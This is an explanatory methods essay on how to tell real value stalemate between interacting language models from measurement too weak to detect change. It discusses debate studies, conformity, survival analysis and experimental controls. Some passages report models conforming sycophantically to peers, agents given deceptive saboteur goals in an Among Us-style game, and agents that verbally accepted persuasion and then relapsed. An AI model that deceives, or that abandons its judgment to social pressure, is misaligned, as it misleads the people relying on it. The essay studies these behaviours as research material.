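# Telling real stalemate from insensitive measurement when AI models with different values interact

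## What it means to say that neither model moved

Developers train large language models toward the conduct they want, and different developers want different things. When asked whether to tell a friend that his novel is bad, one model may usually recommend candour while another recommends tact. Researchers put such models together in debates, joint tasks and simulated societies to test whether contact changes what either one favours. Some find a stalemate, in which neither model changes. A stalemate would be useful to know about, because people who build systems from several models would like to assume that each keeps the values it showed when tested alone. But researchers would also see no change if their study could not detect one.

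The usual design is to test both models, let them interact, and test them again. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models from different developers about moral dilemmas and safety requests, had pairs of them debate opposite sides, and then repeated the questions. After the debates, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions, and GPT-OSS-120B, the least responsive of the four models, had changed 24.4 per cent. Models can change their positions readily, so it is a poor default to assume that they won't.

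### An invented example

Model A and model B discuss 200 dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with kindness. They discuss each dilemma in a separate exchange, so nothing they write about one carries over to the next. Each model answers the dilemma ten times before the exchange and ten times afterwards, with the transcript still in its context. It answers repeatedly because a language model picks its words with some randomness and can answer the same question differently each time. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that put honesty above kindness. Before the exchanges, A scores 70% and B scores 40%.

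Subtracting the earlier percentage from the later one for each dilemma gives 200 changes per model. Their standard deviation, the typical distance of a single change from the average change, is 20 points. Chance alone can produce a spread of that size. If a model favours honesty on a dilemma with a fixed probability of 0.7, the difference between two batches of ten answers has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 20 points. A 20-point jump on one dilemma is therefore weak evidence that the model changed, but the average over all 200 varies much less by chance.

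### The four conditions

A and B form a value-divergent pair if they demonstrably rank values differently before they interact. To claim a stalemate between them is to claim four things:

1. A and B differed at the start.
2. Each took in the other's position.
3. A's change lies inside a margin that the researchers stated in advance.
4. B's change lies inside its margin too.

An agent can hold out against its partner only if the two disagree to begin with. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) gave about 1,200 simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and had each hold about six conversations with partners from other cultures. Under strict scoring, between 1.9 and 6.4 per cent of these agents drifted, depending on the model behind them, but only 32.1 to 44.6 per cent had expressed their assigned values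 in the first two conversations. If an agent with a secular profile argues like a traditionalist from the start, it has no disagreement to maintain when it meets a traditionalist. When Atif and colleagues removed the biographical details from the profiles, the share of GPT-4o agents that expressed their assigned values rose from 44.2 to 71 per cent, and drift rose from 1.9 to 3.7 per cent, though the second drift figure represents three of 82 agents.

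The starting difference also determines which cases to count when calculating how often a model moved. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts that people had described on Reddit. GPT-4.1 found the writer blameless in roughly 80 per cent of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about half, so the two models clearly differed. In debate with Gemini, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict six times, a rate of 0.6 per cent. But the two had agreed at once on 53.6 per cent of the conflicts. Counting only the 464 on which they initially disagreed raises the rate to 1.3 per cent, which is still very low. This was not a stalemate, however, because Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2 per cent of the conflicts, so the fourth condition fails.

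It is harder to show that a model took in an opposing view than to show that it was exposed to one. Sachdeva and van Nuenen showed each model the other's verdict and explanation before asking for a new verdict, and Atif and colleagues told each agent to work out its partner's values before replying. Both arrangements put the opposing view in front of the model, but neither guarantees that the model considered it when answering. A direct check would be to ask A, after the exchange, to state B's position and reasons, and to score what it writes. Without such a check, an unchanged score could mean either that A weighed B's reasons and rejected them or that it didn't consider them.

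The conditions on change include a margin because no finite study can show a change of exactly zero. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of statistical practice, treats "the effect is negligible" as a separate kind of claim, which requires researchers to decide beforehand what counts as too small to matter. Movement means change that the interaction caused. If A's score falls three points after it interacts with B, and the score of a no-contact control, a copy of A that did not interact with any model, also falls three points between the same two tests, then A has not moved.

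### Disposition and expressed stance

A model's disposition is its tendency to choose in a certain way across many situations, including untested ones. Its expressed stance is what it says or chooses on a test. A claim of stalemate is about the models' dispositions, but the only evidence for it is their expressed stances.

A model's stated values often don't predict its behaviour. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, compared the values that 25 models professed on questionnaires with the advice the same models gave in more than 2,000 realistic scenarios, and found that the questionnaire answers predicted the advice poorly. Models would endorse thinking before acting, for example, and then recommend acting on impulse. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found that models' descriptions of their own personality traits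 were stable and coherent but only weakly predicted their behaviour. A model's questionnaire answers could therefore stay the same while its behaviour changed. Geng and colleagues measured both stated beliefs and choices of action, and found that they shifted by different amounts. After debate, Claude-4-Sonnet had changed 24.9 per cent of its stated beliefs and 40 per cent of its choices, while GPT-5 had changed its stated beliefs more than its choices.

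A disposition should also appear under more than one arrangement. GPT-4.1 barely moved when both debaters answered at the same time, but Sachdeva and van Nuenen found it highly conforming when they answered in turn and the later speaker saw the earlier verdict before giving its own. "GPT-4.1 does not move" would therefore describe its behaviour under the first protocol better than its general disposition. The prompt matters at least as much. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five models under five assigned characters and traced 79 per cent of the variation in scores to the character and 21 per cent to the model. The paper takes the 21 per cent as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. That seems fair, but a score taken under a single prompt will mix the effects of character and model in unknown proportion.

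In the example, A's 70 measures the stance A expressed. It is evidence of A's disposition to favour honesty only to the extent that the 200 dilemmas, as worded, resemble the situations the researchers care about.

### Where a change can reside

If A does change, the change must be in its context, its stored memory, or its weights. The context is the text the model has before it as it answers. Stored memory consists of notes that surrounding software saves and inserts into later conversations. The weights are numbers set during training that don't change during conversation.

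Geng and colleagues define a shift as the change that context makes to the probability of an answer, from p(y | x) when the question is asked alone to p(y | x, c) when it follows the accumulated text. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured such an effect without changing any weights. They put other agents' answers, some of them slanted toward or against a value, in a model's prompt and recorded how far the model's own score on that value moved with theirs. On a scale of 0 to 10, a one-point rise in the other agents' average score was associated with a rise of 0.32 points for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B, averaged over 56 values. Removing the other agents' answers from the prompt removes this influence.

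Memory can carry an influence into unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or thrift in the memory of AI agents, then gave them tasks to which the preferences did not apply. All eight models chose worse tool settings, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories.

Without memory or further training, a model carries nothing from one conversation into the next. Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default: the programmer must resend the whole history with every request. Suppose a team lets A and B debate, then repeats the test in a fresh session. Because the weights are frozen and the context is cleared, the debate cannot affect the result, and the team will report perfect stability whatever B argued.

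| When the second test takes place | What it can pick up |
|---|---|
| In the same exchange, transcript in view | The effect of the context |
| In a new conversation, with memory kept | Whatever the memory carried over |
| In a new conversation, with no memory and frozen weights | Chance variation only |
| In a new conversation, after training on the transcripts | A change in the weights |

When a model is tested inside the exchange, with the transcript in view, its answer may depend a good deal on the text just above, including its own words. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and then observed their behaviour, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. For sycophancy, the habit of going along with others, intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.47 within a conversation, but the correlation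 collapsed across separate ones. Implicit bias, which they attribute to training, stayed almost the same from session to session. The second test in the running example takes place inside the exchange, so a flat score would mean that A held its position with B's arguments in view. It would leave open what A does after training on such exchanges.

### Three explanations of a flat result

Suppose model A's average falls from 70 to 68. A may not have changed, and the two-point drop may be noise. A may have changed, but too little to distinguish from noise with only 200 dilemmas. Or it may have changed in a way that this score doesn't measure.

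The standard error measures noise by estimating how far the average would typically fall from its true value if the researchers repeated the study. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of dilemmas, which here is 20 / √200, or 1.41 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed change, from −4.8 to +0.8. Intervals built this way contain the true change in 95 per cent of repeated studies, provided the researchers stick to a fixed plan. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce a difference of at least two points in either direction if A had not changed at all and the other assumptions held. Here it is 0.16, or about one in six. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not.

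A true fall of four points fits the data exactly as well as no change does, because the observed change of −2 lies midway between 0 and −4. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that A did not move. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same mistake in a medical trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The trial had 100 patients, far fewer than the 1,800 that a calculation had called for, so it had a 5 per cent chance of a significant result even if the treatments differed by the amount that mattered. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed for a gap of 20 percentage points in cure rates.

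Many non-significant results together do not prove that there is no effect either. Altman and Bland note that only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks reached significance, yet the combined data showed a 22 per cent reduction in deaths. *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004) describes a study that dismissed an operation as ineffective even though its confidence interval included an 18 per cent absolute reduction in risk. A claim of "no change that matters" needs a confidence interval that fits inside the margin, which is the idea behind equivalence testing.

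Percentages can mislead about the size of a change, so some studies use log-odds instead. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A's 70 per cent gives odds of 70 to 30 and log-odds of 0.85. B's 40 per cent gives log-odds of −0.41, and an even split gives zero. A rise from 70 to 75 per cent adds 0.25 to the log-odds, while a rise from 90 to 95 adds 0.75, because it halves the probability of the alternative. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measure inertia in log-odds, as the amount by which giving a verdict in one round raises the log-odds of giving it again in the next. An inertia of 1 would multiply the odds by about 2.7.

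This arithmetic does not address whether the score can show a change at all. A model may refuse to answer the question, or its score may already be at the end of the scale. Researchers may also define change in a way that hides it. Atif and colleagues compared each agent's position in its first two conversations with its position over its complete history, which includes those two conversations, about a third of the total. If an agent changed its views in its fifth conversation, this method would average its later positions with its earlier ones, making the change look smaller. Scoring more agents the same way would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove the overlap between the two periods being compared.

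## Outcomes that look like stalemate but are not

Researchers may mistake other outcomes for a stalemate even when their score can detect change. One or both models may change while the two still disagree at the end of an exchange, or while their average score stays the same. Models A and B, which begin at 70 and 40 per cent for honesty, can illustrate each case, and the moral debates that Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran include real examples of several.

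### Disagreement that outlasts movement

Suppose model A falls from 70 to 60 per cent on some measure and model B rises from 40 to 50. The gap between them has shrunk from 30 points to ten, but a study that records only whether a pair reached agreement would count this as a deadlock. Two models can also swap answers on a single dilemma. If A starts by recommending honesty and B tact, and each adopts the other's answer, they disagree as much as before, although both have changed their answers.

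Sachdeva and van Nuenen recorded verdict revisions as well as agreement. They used the 1,000 posts, from a set of 3,272 Reddit posts, on which commenters had disagreed most. Each model chose one of five verdicts: the writer is to blame, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post gives too little information. When two models disagreed, each received the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. The researchers instructed the models to put a correct verdict above agreement and not to switch to a wrong verdict for the sake of consensus. The results below are for models that answered at the same time.

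| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

All the percentages are shares of the full 1,000 dilemmas. (Those for Claude and Gemini add up to 103, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

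The 174 debates in which GPT-4.1 and Gemini never agreed look like stalemates, but Gemini may have changed its verdict in many of them. It changed its verdict in 412 debates, and only 290 debates went from disagreement to agreement, so it must have changed its verdict in at least 122 of the 174. However, an appendix table appears to show Gemini keeping its first verdict in most of the 174. The two counts can't both be right, and without a reliable one we can't tell how many of these debates were stalemates.

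How often a pair ends in disagreement also depends on its instructions. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen changed the prompt to give agreement the same weight as a correct verdict, GPT-4.1 revised about five times as often against Claude and 18 times as often against Gemini. The share of debates without agreement fell from 9.4 to 6.2 per cent for Claude and GPT-4.1 and from 17.4 to 7.3 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but rose from 11.5 to 12.9 per cent for Claude and Gemini. Sachdeva and van Nuenen nonetheless concluded that agreement did not rise substantially, and the abstract of the workshop version, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, describes prompts as often driving the models apart. Of these figures, only those for Claude and Gemini support either claim. With an adversarial prompt, GPT-4.1 and Gemini failed to agree in 23.9 per cent of debates, so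 this pair's deadlock rate could be anywhere from 7 to 24 per cent, depending on a few lines of instruction.

A model can also keep its verdict but change its reasons. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. They scored the similarity of two explanations by dividing the number of shared values by the number of distinct values across both lists. Two lists of five that share two values score 2/8, or 0.25, and two that share three score 3/7, or 0.43. In debates that moved from disagreement to agreement, similarity rose by 30 to 60 per cent. In unresolved debates it rose by 6 to 17 per cent, for example from 0.229 to 0.270 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini.

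Only that last rise was even mildly significant, and the paper's figures star any result with p below 0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. The other two pairs had just 94 and 115 unresolved debates, too few to conclude that their reasoning did not converge. Even a significant rise would not be conclusive, because from the second round on, the prompt told each model to respond to the other's points. This could bring the same values into both explanations without changing what either model favoured. The researchers tried to prevent this by asking the labelling model to pick out only the values used in assigning fault.

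### One side moved

If A stays at 70 and B rises from 40 to 60, A has held its position, but the pair has not reached a stalemate. GPT-4.1's debates come close to this pattern. On the 339 dilemmas where Claude and GPT-4.1 disagreed at the start, Claude changed its verdict 83 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 changed its verdict 9 per cent of the time.

Some of GPT-4.1's steadiness in debate may come from sticking to what it has already said rather than from firm views about blame. In another experiment, Sachdeva and van Nuenen put every dilemma to each model alone, three times. GPT-4.1's solo verdict differed from its opening verdict in the debates on 13 to 15 per cent of dilemmas, although no opponent had yet argued with it in either setting. During the debates it revised fewer verdicts, 9 per cent against Claude and 1.3 per cent against Gemini, counting only dilemmas on which the pair disagreed.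 The solo prompt had different wording, which may account for part of the gap. Still, GPT-4.1 seems more likely to reach the same verdict when its earlier one is in the conversation than when it judges afresh.

Gemini's solo verdicts differed from its opening debate verdicts on about 46 per cent of dilemmas. It put the blame wholly on the other party about 27 per cent of the time under the solo prompt and about 51 per cent under the debate prompt, before it had seen any opponent's answer. A team that used the solo prompt for its first test and the debate prompt for its second would wrongly attribute the change caused by the wording to the opponent. A no-contact control has to use the same prompt as the debates.

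GPT-4.1's steadiness also disappeared when the models took turns. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90 per cent of debates ended in the first round, compared with about 40 per cent when the order was reversed. About 90 per cent of debates in which Gemini answered second also ended in the first round. When all three models took part, they reached agreement on virtually every dilemma.

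Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated these tendencies with a statistical model that gives each possible verdict a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For model m, dilemma d and round r, the score of verdict v is

θ(m,v) + φ(d,v) + α(m) × [v was m's last verdict] + γ_prev(m) × n_prev + γ_within(m) × n_within

The first two terms account for a model's general tendency to give a verdict and for how well the verdict suits the dilemma. The bracket equals 1 if the model gave that verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia. n_prev counts how often the verdict came up in earlier rounds, and n_within counts how often models that had already answered in the current round gave it, so the two γ terms measure conformity. Raising e to the power of each estimate gives an odds ratio, the factor that multiplies the odds of a verdict.

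| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Per mention in earlier rounds | Per mention in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

If GPT-4.1 would otherwise give a verdict 20 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 68 per cent when another model has just given that verdict in the same round. GPT-4.1 has the strongest inertia and the strongest same-round conformity of the three models, and the two effects are almost equal. Claude hardly responds to a verdict from the same round. More complex versions of the statistical model mostly gave smaller estimates but left the order of the three models unchanged.

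These numbers may not hold for other models, or even for a second run. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each condition only once to save money, although the models' answers involved randomness. They expect the totals across 1,000 dilemmas to be stable, but individual verdicts could change. They also note that newer models, which reason at length before answering, have superseded the three they tested.

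Their finding that GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant "inheritance" of Gemini's values adds little to the case that it resisted Gemini. They counted a value as inherited only if the model took it up after changing its verdict and only its opponent had invoked it in the first round. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict against Gemini six times, so only six debates could count. In the other 458 debates where the two models disagreed, GPT-4.1 could have adopted all of Gemini's values without changing its verdict, and the measure would have missed it. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) restricts its analysis in a similar way. Its experimenters planted a moral position in a model's prompt and then argued against it, but they analysed persistence only in trials where the model had adopted the position. This suits a study of how long an adopted view lasts, but it leaves out what happened when models did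 not adopt it.

### No difference at the start

If A and B both start and end at 70 per cent, neither has resisted the other's influence, because they started in the same position. The same is true of agents that were assigned personas with opposing values but never expressed those values.

When models answer in turn, the second may adopt the first's verdict before researchers can measure how the two differ. Claude and GPT-4.1 gave the same first verdict on 66.1 per cent of dilemmas when neither saw the other's answer, and on nearly 90 per cent when GPT-4.1 answered after Claude. On roughly a quarter of the dilemmas, GPT-4.1 seems to have joined a verdict it would not have given independently. The revision rate misses this because it compares a model's later verdicts with its first, and Claude had already influenced GPT-4.1's first verdict. These debates are therefore recorded as if the two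 models had agreed independently.

When Claude answered after GPT-4.1, the two agreed in the first round about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 66.1 per cent in the simultaneous debates. Reading GPT-4.1's verdict may have pushed Claude away from it, but the slightly different prompts used in the two formats may also explain the gap. Either way, a study of sequential debate needs to collect each model's verdict on the same dilemmas before that model sees any other's.

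### Changes that cancel

Suppose contact with B raises A's score by 20 points on half of the 200 dilemmas and lowers it by 20 on the rest, so A's average stays at 70. This could happen if B argued for honesty on some dilemmas and for tact on others, and A followed B each time.

The spread of the changes would reveal this. Chance alone gives them a standard deviation of about 20 points, and adding real changes of 20 points in both directions raises it to √(20² + 20²), or about 28. With 200 dilemmas, a standard deviation of 20 has a standard error of only about one point, so 28 would be clearly higher than the standard deviation in a no-contact control. Researchers can also score each change as toward or away from the position B took on that dilemma. A's average change would then be 20 points instead of zero.

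Opposite revisions partly cancelled out in Claude's debates with Gemini. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that Claude most often switched from blaming the other party alone to blaming both sides, in 12.8 per cent of the cases they counted. Its next most common revision, in 7.4 per cent, was the reverse. Together, these revisions changed Claude's verdict in 20.2 per cent of cases, but comparing verdict totals before and after would show a net shift of only 5.4 points from them.

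Averaging over the two models can also hide movement. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It describes each agent as keeping a tally for every possible answer and giving each answer with a probability equal to its share of the tally. After each round, the agent adds the answers it has seen, including its own. If the agents it hears from are, on average, as likely as it is to give the correct answer, its expected probability of giving that answer stays constant from round to round, a property that makes the process a martingale. Individual agents still move, some toward the correct answer and some away from it.

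That condition fails because A and B lean different ways, so each should drift toward the other. If A starts with a tally of seven answers for honesty and three for tact, and B with four and six, then in one round each model adds two answers to its tally, one from A and one from B. On average, 1.1 of the two favour honesty. A's expected share for honesty falls from 70 per cent to 67.5 per cent (8.1/12), and B's rises from 40 per cent to 42.5 per cent (5.1/12). The gap between them narrows from 30 points to 25, while their average stays at 55 per cent.

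Choi and colleagues had five agents debate questions from seven benchmarks. The agents' average accuracy stayed essentially flat over the rounds, but the accuracy of their majority vote was less steady. On school mathematics problems, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B got 87.3 per cent right by voting without debate and 78.0 per cent right by voting after five rounds, not far above the 73.9 per cent for a single copy. A vote would lose accuracy in this way if the copies had come to share one another's errors, because the majority could then correct fewer of them. The agents were mostly identical and the questions mainly had right answers, so the experiments don't show how models with different values behave. They do show that a flat average is poor evidence that the agents did not change.

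### Agreement that does not last

Suppose A starts at 70 per cent, falls to 50 while B is arguing with it, and is back at 70 when the researchers test it the next day. Anyone who saw only the two test scores would conclude that A had never given way, although a reader of the transcript would say that B had persuaded it.

*Persuaded but Not Aligned* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language-model agents deceptive goals in a setting based on Among Us, a game in which hidden saboteurs try to avoid detection. The researchers presented the agents with a structured moral argument for cooperation, then later tested them under neutral prompts, without that pressure. Sixty-nine per cent of the agents accepted the argument in words, but only 46 per cent kept cooperating. Nearly all the agents whose words and later behaviour differed had agreed and then lapsed, so about a third of those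 that accepted the argument did not keep cooperating.

The meaning of the 46 per cent depends on whether the agents still had the transcript or a stored memory of it. If they had neither, 46 per cent would simply be the rate at which such agents cooperate under a neutral prompt. To attribute the result to the argument, researchers need to run the same test on agents that never heard it. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) similarly compares how agents doing web research behave after a successful persuasion attempt, after a failed one, and with no attempt at all. The runs without an attempt are the safer baseline, because agents that give in may have differed from those that don't before anyone tried to persuade them.

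In the reverse condition of the relapse experiment, where the argument pushed agents toward worse conduct, verbal acceptance accurately tracked the later shift in behaviour. If that pattern holds for pairs of models with different values, one model's concessions may be good evidence that it has moved, while its partner's may be poor evidence.

Whether a change followed by a relapse counts as a stalemate depends on the period the claim covers. A developer who wants to know what A will favour next week may be satisfied that it returned to 70, but one who has A and B approving decisions together needs to know that A had moved to 50 before returning.

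### A run that stopped too early

If A has not changed its answer when an exchange ends after four rounds, it might still have changed it in the fifth. Statisticians call such an observation censored because the researchers know only that A had not changed its answer by round four, not whether or when it would have done so later. Recording the result as "no movement" assumes that A would not have changed its answer in a longer exchange.

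Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for data such as the time from diagnosis to death, makes use of censored observations without guessing how they would have ended. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, and Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, have both applied it to language models. The hazard h(t) is the probability that a model changes in round t, given that it has not changed before. The survival function S(t) is the probability that it has still not changed after round t. It is the product of the chances of getting through each round:

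S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose A and B disagree on 100 dilemmas, and A changes its answer on five of them in the first round after reading B's case. The researchers then run short of money and stop 45 of the remaining exchanges. In the second round, A changes its answer on ten of the 50 still running. The Kaplan–Meier method uses the hazard for each round, which is the share of running exchanges in which A changes its answer. The hazards are 5/100 and 10/50, so the estimated share of answers unchanged after two rounds is 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76. The method thus estimates that A would change its answer on 24 per cent of the dilemmas within two rounds, assuming that the stopped exchanges would have gone like the others. Dividing the 15 changes by 100 dilemmas gives only 15 per cent, because it counts the 45 stopped exchanges as if A had kept its answer through both rounds.

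The hazards also show that A became four times as likely to change in the second round, which can't be seen from a single total. Li and colleagues found that risk can build up in this way. They took factual questions that nine models had answered correctly and followed each with up to eight challenges, such as misleading hints and appeals to expert opinion. In a test set of 140 conversations, 88 produced a wrong answer, on average in round 5.7. Since no failure could come after round eight, at least two in five must have come after round four, and a four-round limit would have missed them. Moral verdicts under pressure from another model may change earlier or later than this.

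Bogdanov and colleagues gave agents 20 chances to take a small reward at once or wait for a larger one, a version of the marshmallow test. Across 84,540 runs of eight models, about 82 per cent of agents waited to the end and were therefore censored at step 20. About 6 per cent took the reward at the first step, after which the risk of taking it was low overall. But for two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, the risk rose again late in the run, so a test that stopped halfway would have underestimated it.

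Bogdanov and colleagues compared agents that could see what their peers were doing with agents that could not. They used a regression in which the log-odds of the hazard equal a baseline for each step plus an effect for each condition. The odds ratio between isolated and observing agents was 0.99 (p = 0.51). In a study of A and B, the same regression could compare exchanges with B against a no-contact control in which A answers the same dilemma repeatedly on its own. The control is essential because the method counts any first change as an event. If A recommends honesty with a fixed probability of 0.7 and each answer is independent, 30 per cent of its initial "honesty" answers will flip in the next round without any influence from B.

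Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates are censored in two ways. The four-round limit cut off the unresolved ones, and every other debate stopped as soon as the models agreed. When Gemini adopted GPT-4.1's verdict in round two, GPT-4.1 faced no further argument on that dilemma. Of the 464 debates between them that began in disagreement, 290 ended in agreement, nearly all because Gemini conceded, so GPT-4.1's six revisions understate how often it might have changed its verdict under longer pressure. The Kaplan–Meier method can't fully correct for this, because Gemini may have conceded soonest where GPT-4.1's case was strongest. A scripted opponent that kept arguing its first position for a fixed number of rounds would test GPT-4.1 equally on every dilemma.

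## Checking that the measure can register a change

Even against a scripted opponent, GPT-4.1's verdicts might stay the same only because they were too coarse to show that it had made concessions. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare a new drug with an old one and find no difference.

### Assay sensitivity

A clinical trial's assay sensitivity is its ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Drug regulators and manufacturers named and defined this property in *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), an International Conference on Harmonisation guideline usually called ICH E10. If patients on a new antidepressant improve as much as patients on an established one, both drugs may have worked. Or neither may have worked, because the patients were recovering anyway or had stopped taking their pills.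 The second possibility is a practical concern because established drugs for depression and several other conditions often fail to beat a placebo.

Finding a difference between a new drug and an established one shows that a trial could detect one, but when a trial finds no difference, its investigators need other evidence that it could have. They can point to earlier trials of the same design in which the established drug reliably beat a placebo, or they can add a third group of patients who take a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new drug matches the established one, the match is evidence that the new drug works too.

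Researchers who study language models can rarely rely on earlier trials, because developers replace models within months and small changes to a prompt can alter the results. So they need to include controls in each study.

### Controls for a pair of models

For models A and B, the positive control could be a copy of A told to put tact first. The copy of A that has no contact with B should read a neutral text between its two tests. This text should be about as long as the debates, because a long context can change a model's answers regardless of its content.

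| A after meeting B | Positive control | No-contact control | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Changes | Flat | A did not change by as much as the positive control did |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | None, because the measure missed a known change |
| Changes | Changes | Changes equally | No sign that B caused the change |
| Flat | Changes | Changes | B offset a change that would have happened anyway |

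In the last row, if the no-contact copy falls from 70 to 67 while the copy that met B stays at 70, B has raised A's score by three points relative to where it would have been. This is easy to mistake for a stalemate because the score of the copy that met B doesn't change.

A positive control also has to produce a change about as large as the one the team wants to detect. Suppose the instruction to put tact first lowers A's score from 70 to 5. If the team tested only five dilemmas, the standard error would be 20 / √5, or 8.9 points, and the measure would still pass the control because a 65-point fall is easy to see. But the team would have little hope of seeing the four-point fall it cares about, which is less than half a standard error.

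Researchers can create a smaller change by mixing answers. Replacing 123 of A's 2,000 answers at random with answers from the tact-first copy lowers the expected score by four points. Replacing 31 lowers it by about one point, and replacing 246 by about eight. An analyst then runs the usual analysis without knowing which sets were altered. This check is most useful when a second model scores free text, because nobody knows in advance how small a difference its scores will reflect.

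Planted answers test only the scoring. To learn whether A's answers could have changed at all under the study's prompts, researchers have to push A itself, at several strengths. Sometimes a study includes such a test by accident. For example, GPT-4.1 conformed when it answered second, which shows that its verdicts could register a change, though under a different protocol from the one in which it held firm.

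### Pushing a model by degrees

Liu and colleagues showed a target model answers from five other agents and varied in 11 steps how strongly those answers were slanted. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values, which range from equality and forgiveness to wealth and public image and come from a psychological questionnaire called the Schwartz Value Survey. A judge model rated every answer from 0 (a clear no) to 10 (a clear yes), with the scale reversed for negatively worded questions.

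For each value they then fitted a straight line:

y = β × x̄ + c + ε

Here x̄ is the average score of the five agents, y is the target's score, c is a constant and ε is the error. The slope β is how many points the target's score rises when its peers' average rises by one point. The 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B mentioned earlier are averages of this slope. GPT-4o (0.41), GPT-3.5-Turbo (0.45) and Qwen3-8B (0.56) fall between them.

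These slopes give a rough idea of the change to expect between A and B. If A's peers scored 40, like B, instead of 70, like A, A's score would fall by about 10 points with Llama's slope and about 18 with Gemma's. One partner could have a much smaller effect, because in the experiment five agents spoke at once and the prompt told the target to examine their answers and give an updated one, which encourages a change.

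How strongly a model responds to its peers on one value is a poor guide to how strongly it responds on another. For GPT-4o, the peers' average accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in its scores on detachment from worldly concerns but only 5 per cent on honesty. Liu and colleagues found that when the peers' average explains little of the variation, the model's score usually also changes little as that average changes. A team studying honesty therefore can't use a different value as its positive control, even if the effect there is large.

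How a model responds to strong pushes is also an imperfect guide to how it responds to weak ones. Liu and colleagues estimated Qwen3-8B's slopes separately from the five weakest settings and the four strongest. Across the 56 values, the two sets of slopes had a rank correlation of 0.55, where 1 would mean an identical order. This shows some stability, as Liu and colleagues conclude, but a researcher who knew only which values shifted most under strong pushes would often misjudge which shifted most under weak ones. Part of the mismatch must be noise, since each slope rests on only four or five settings.

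Liu and colleagues also ran a control for tone, in which the peers wrote with great confidence but had no instruction about the value being tested. Across ten values, the gap between the target's highest and lowest scores averaged 1.94 points in this control, compared with 6.12 when the peers argued for or against the value. The researchers conclude that about 68 per cent of the original effect came from what the peers said about the value and the rest from conformity to a confident style.

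The share due to style may be smaller than that. The gap between the highest and lowest scores can't be negative, so random variation alone makes it larger than zero on average. For eleven scores that vary randomly with a standard deviation of half a point, the average gap is about 1.6. Chance inflates a small gap proportionally more than a large one, so the tone-only figure is probably the more inflated of the two. Running the target 11 times with neutral peers would show how large a gap chance produces, and so how much of the 1.94 needs another explanation.

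### Low slopes for prosocial values

On Qwen3-8B, the slopes were shallowest for values concerned with the welfare of others. They averaged 0.42 for universalism, which includes equality and peace, and 0.47 for benevolence, which includes honesty and loyalty. Together these averaged 0.45, compared with 0.60 to 0.62 for the three other broad groups in Schwartz's scheme. Liu and colleagues infer that prosocial values are more resistant to influence.

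Models usually endorse equality and honesty strongly, so their scores may have started close to 10. If the peers had pushed upwards, a flat response would have shown only that the scores had no room to rise. This was probably not the case, because according to an appendix, the researchers pushed a model toward 10 when its unprompted score on a value was below 6, and toward 0 otherwise. A model that scored 9 on equality therefore met peers who rejected equality, and its score could fall by nine points. Another appendix describes the direction of the pushes as varying, which could mean that some went upwards as well. Those would hardly affect the slope, because the peers' scores would have had little room to rise either.

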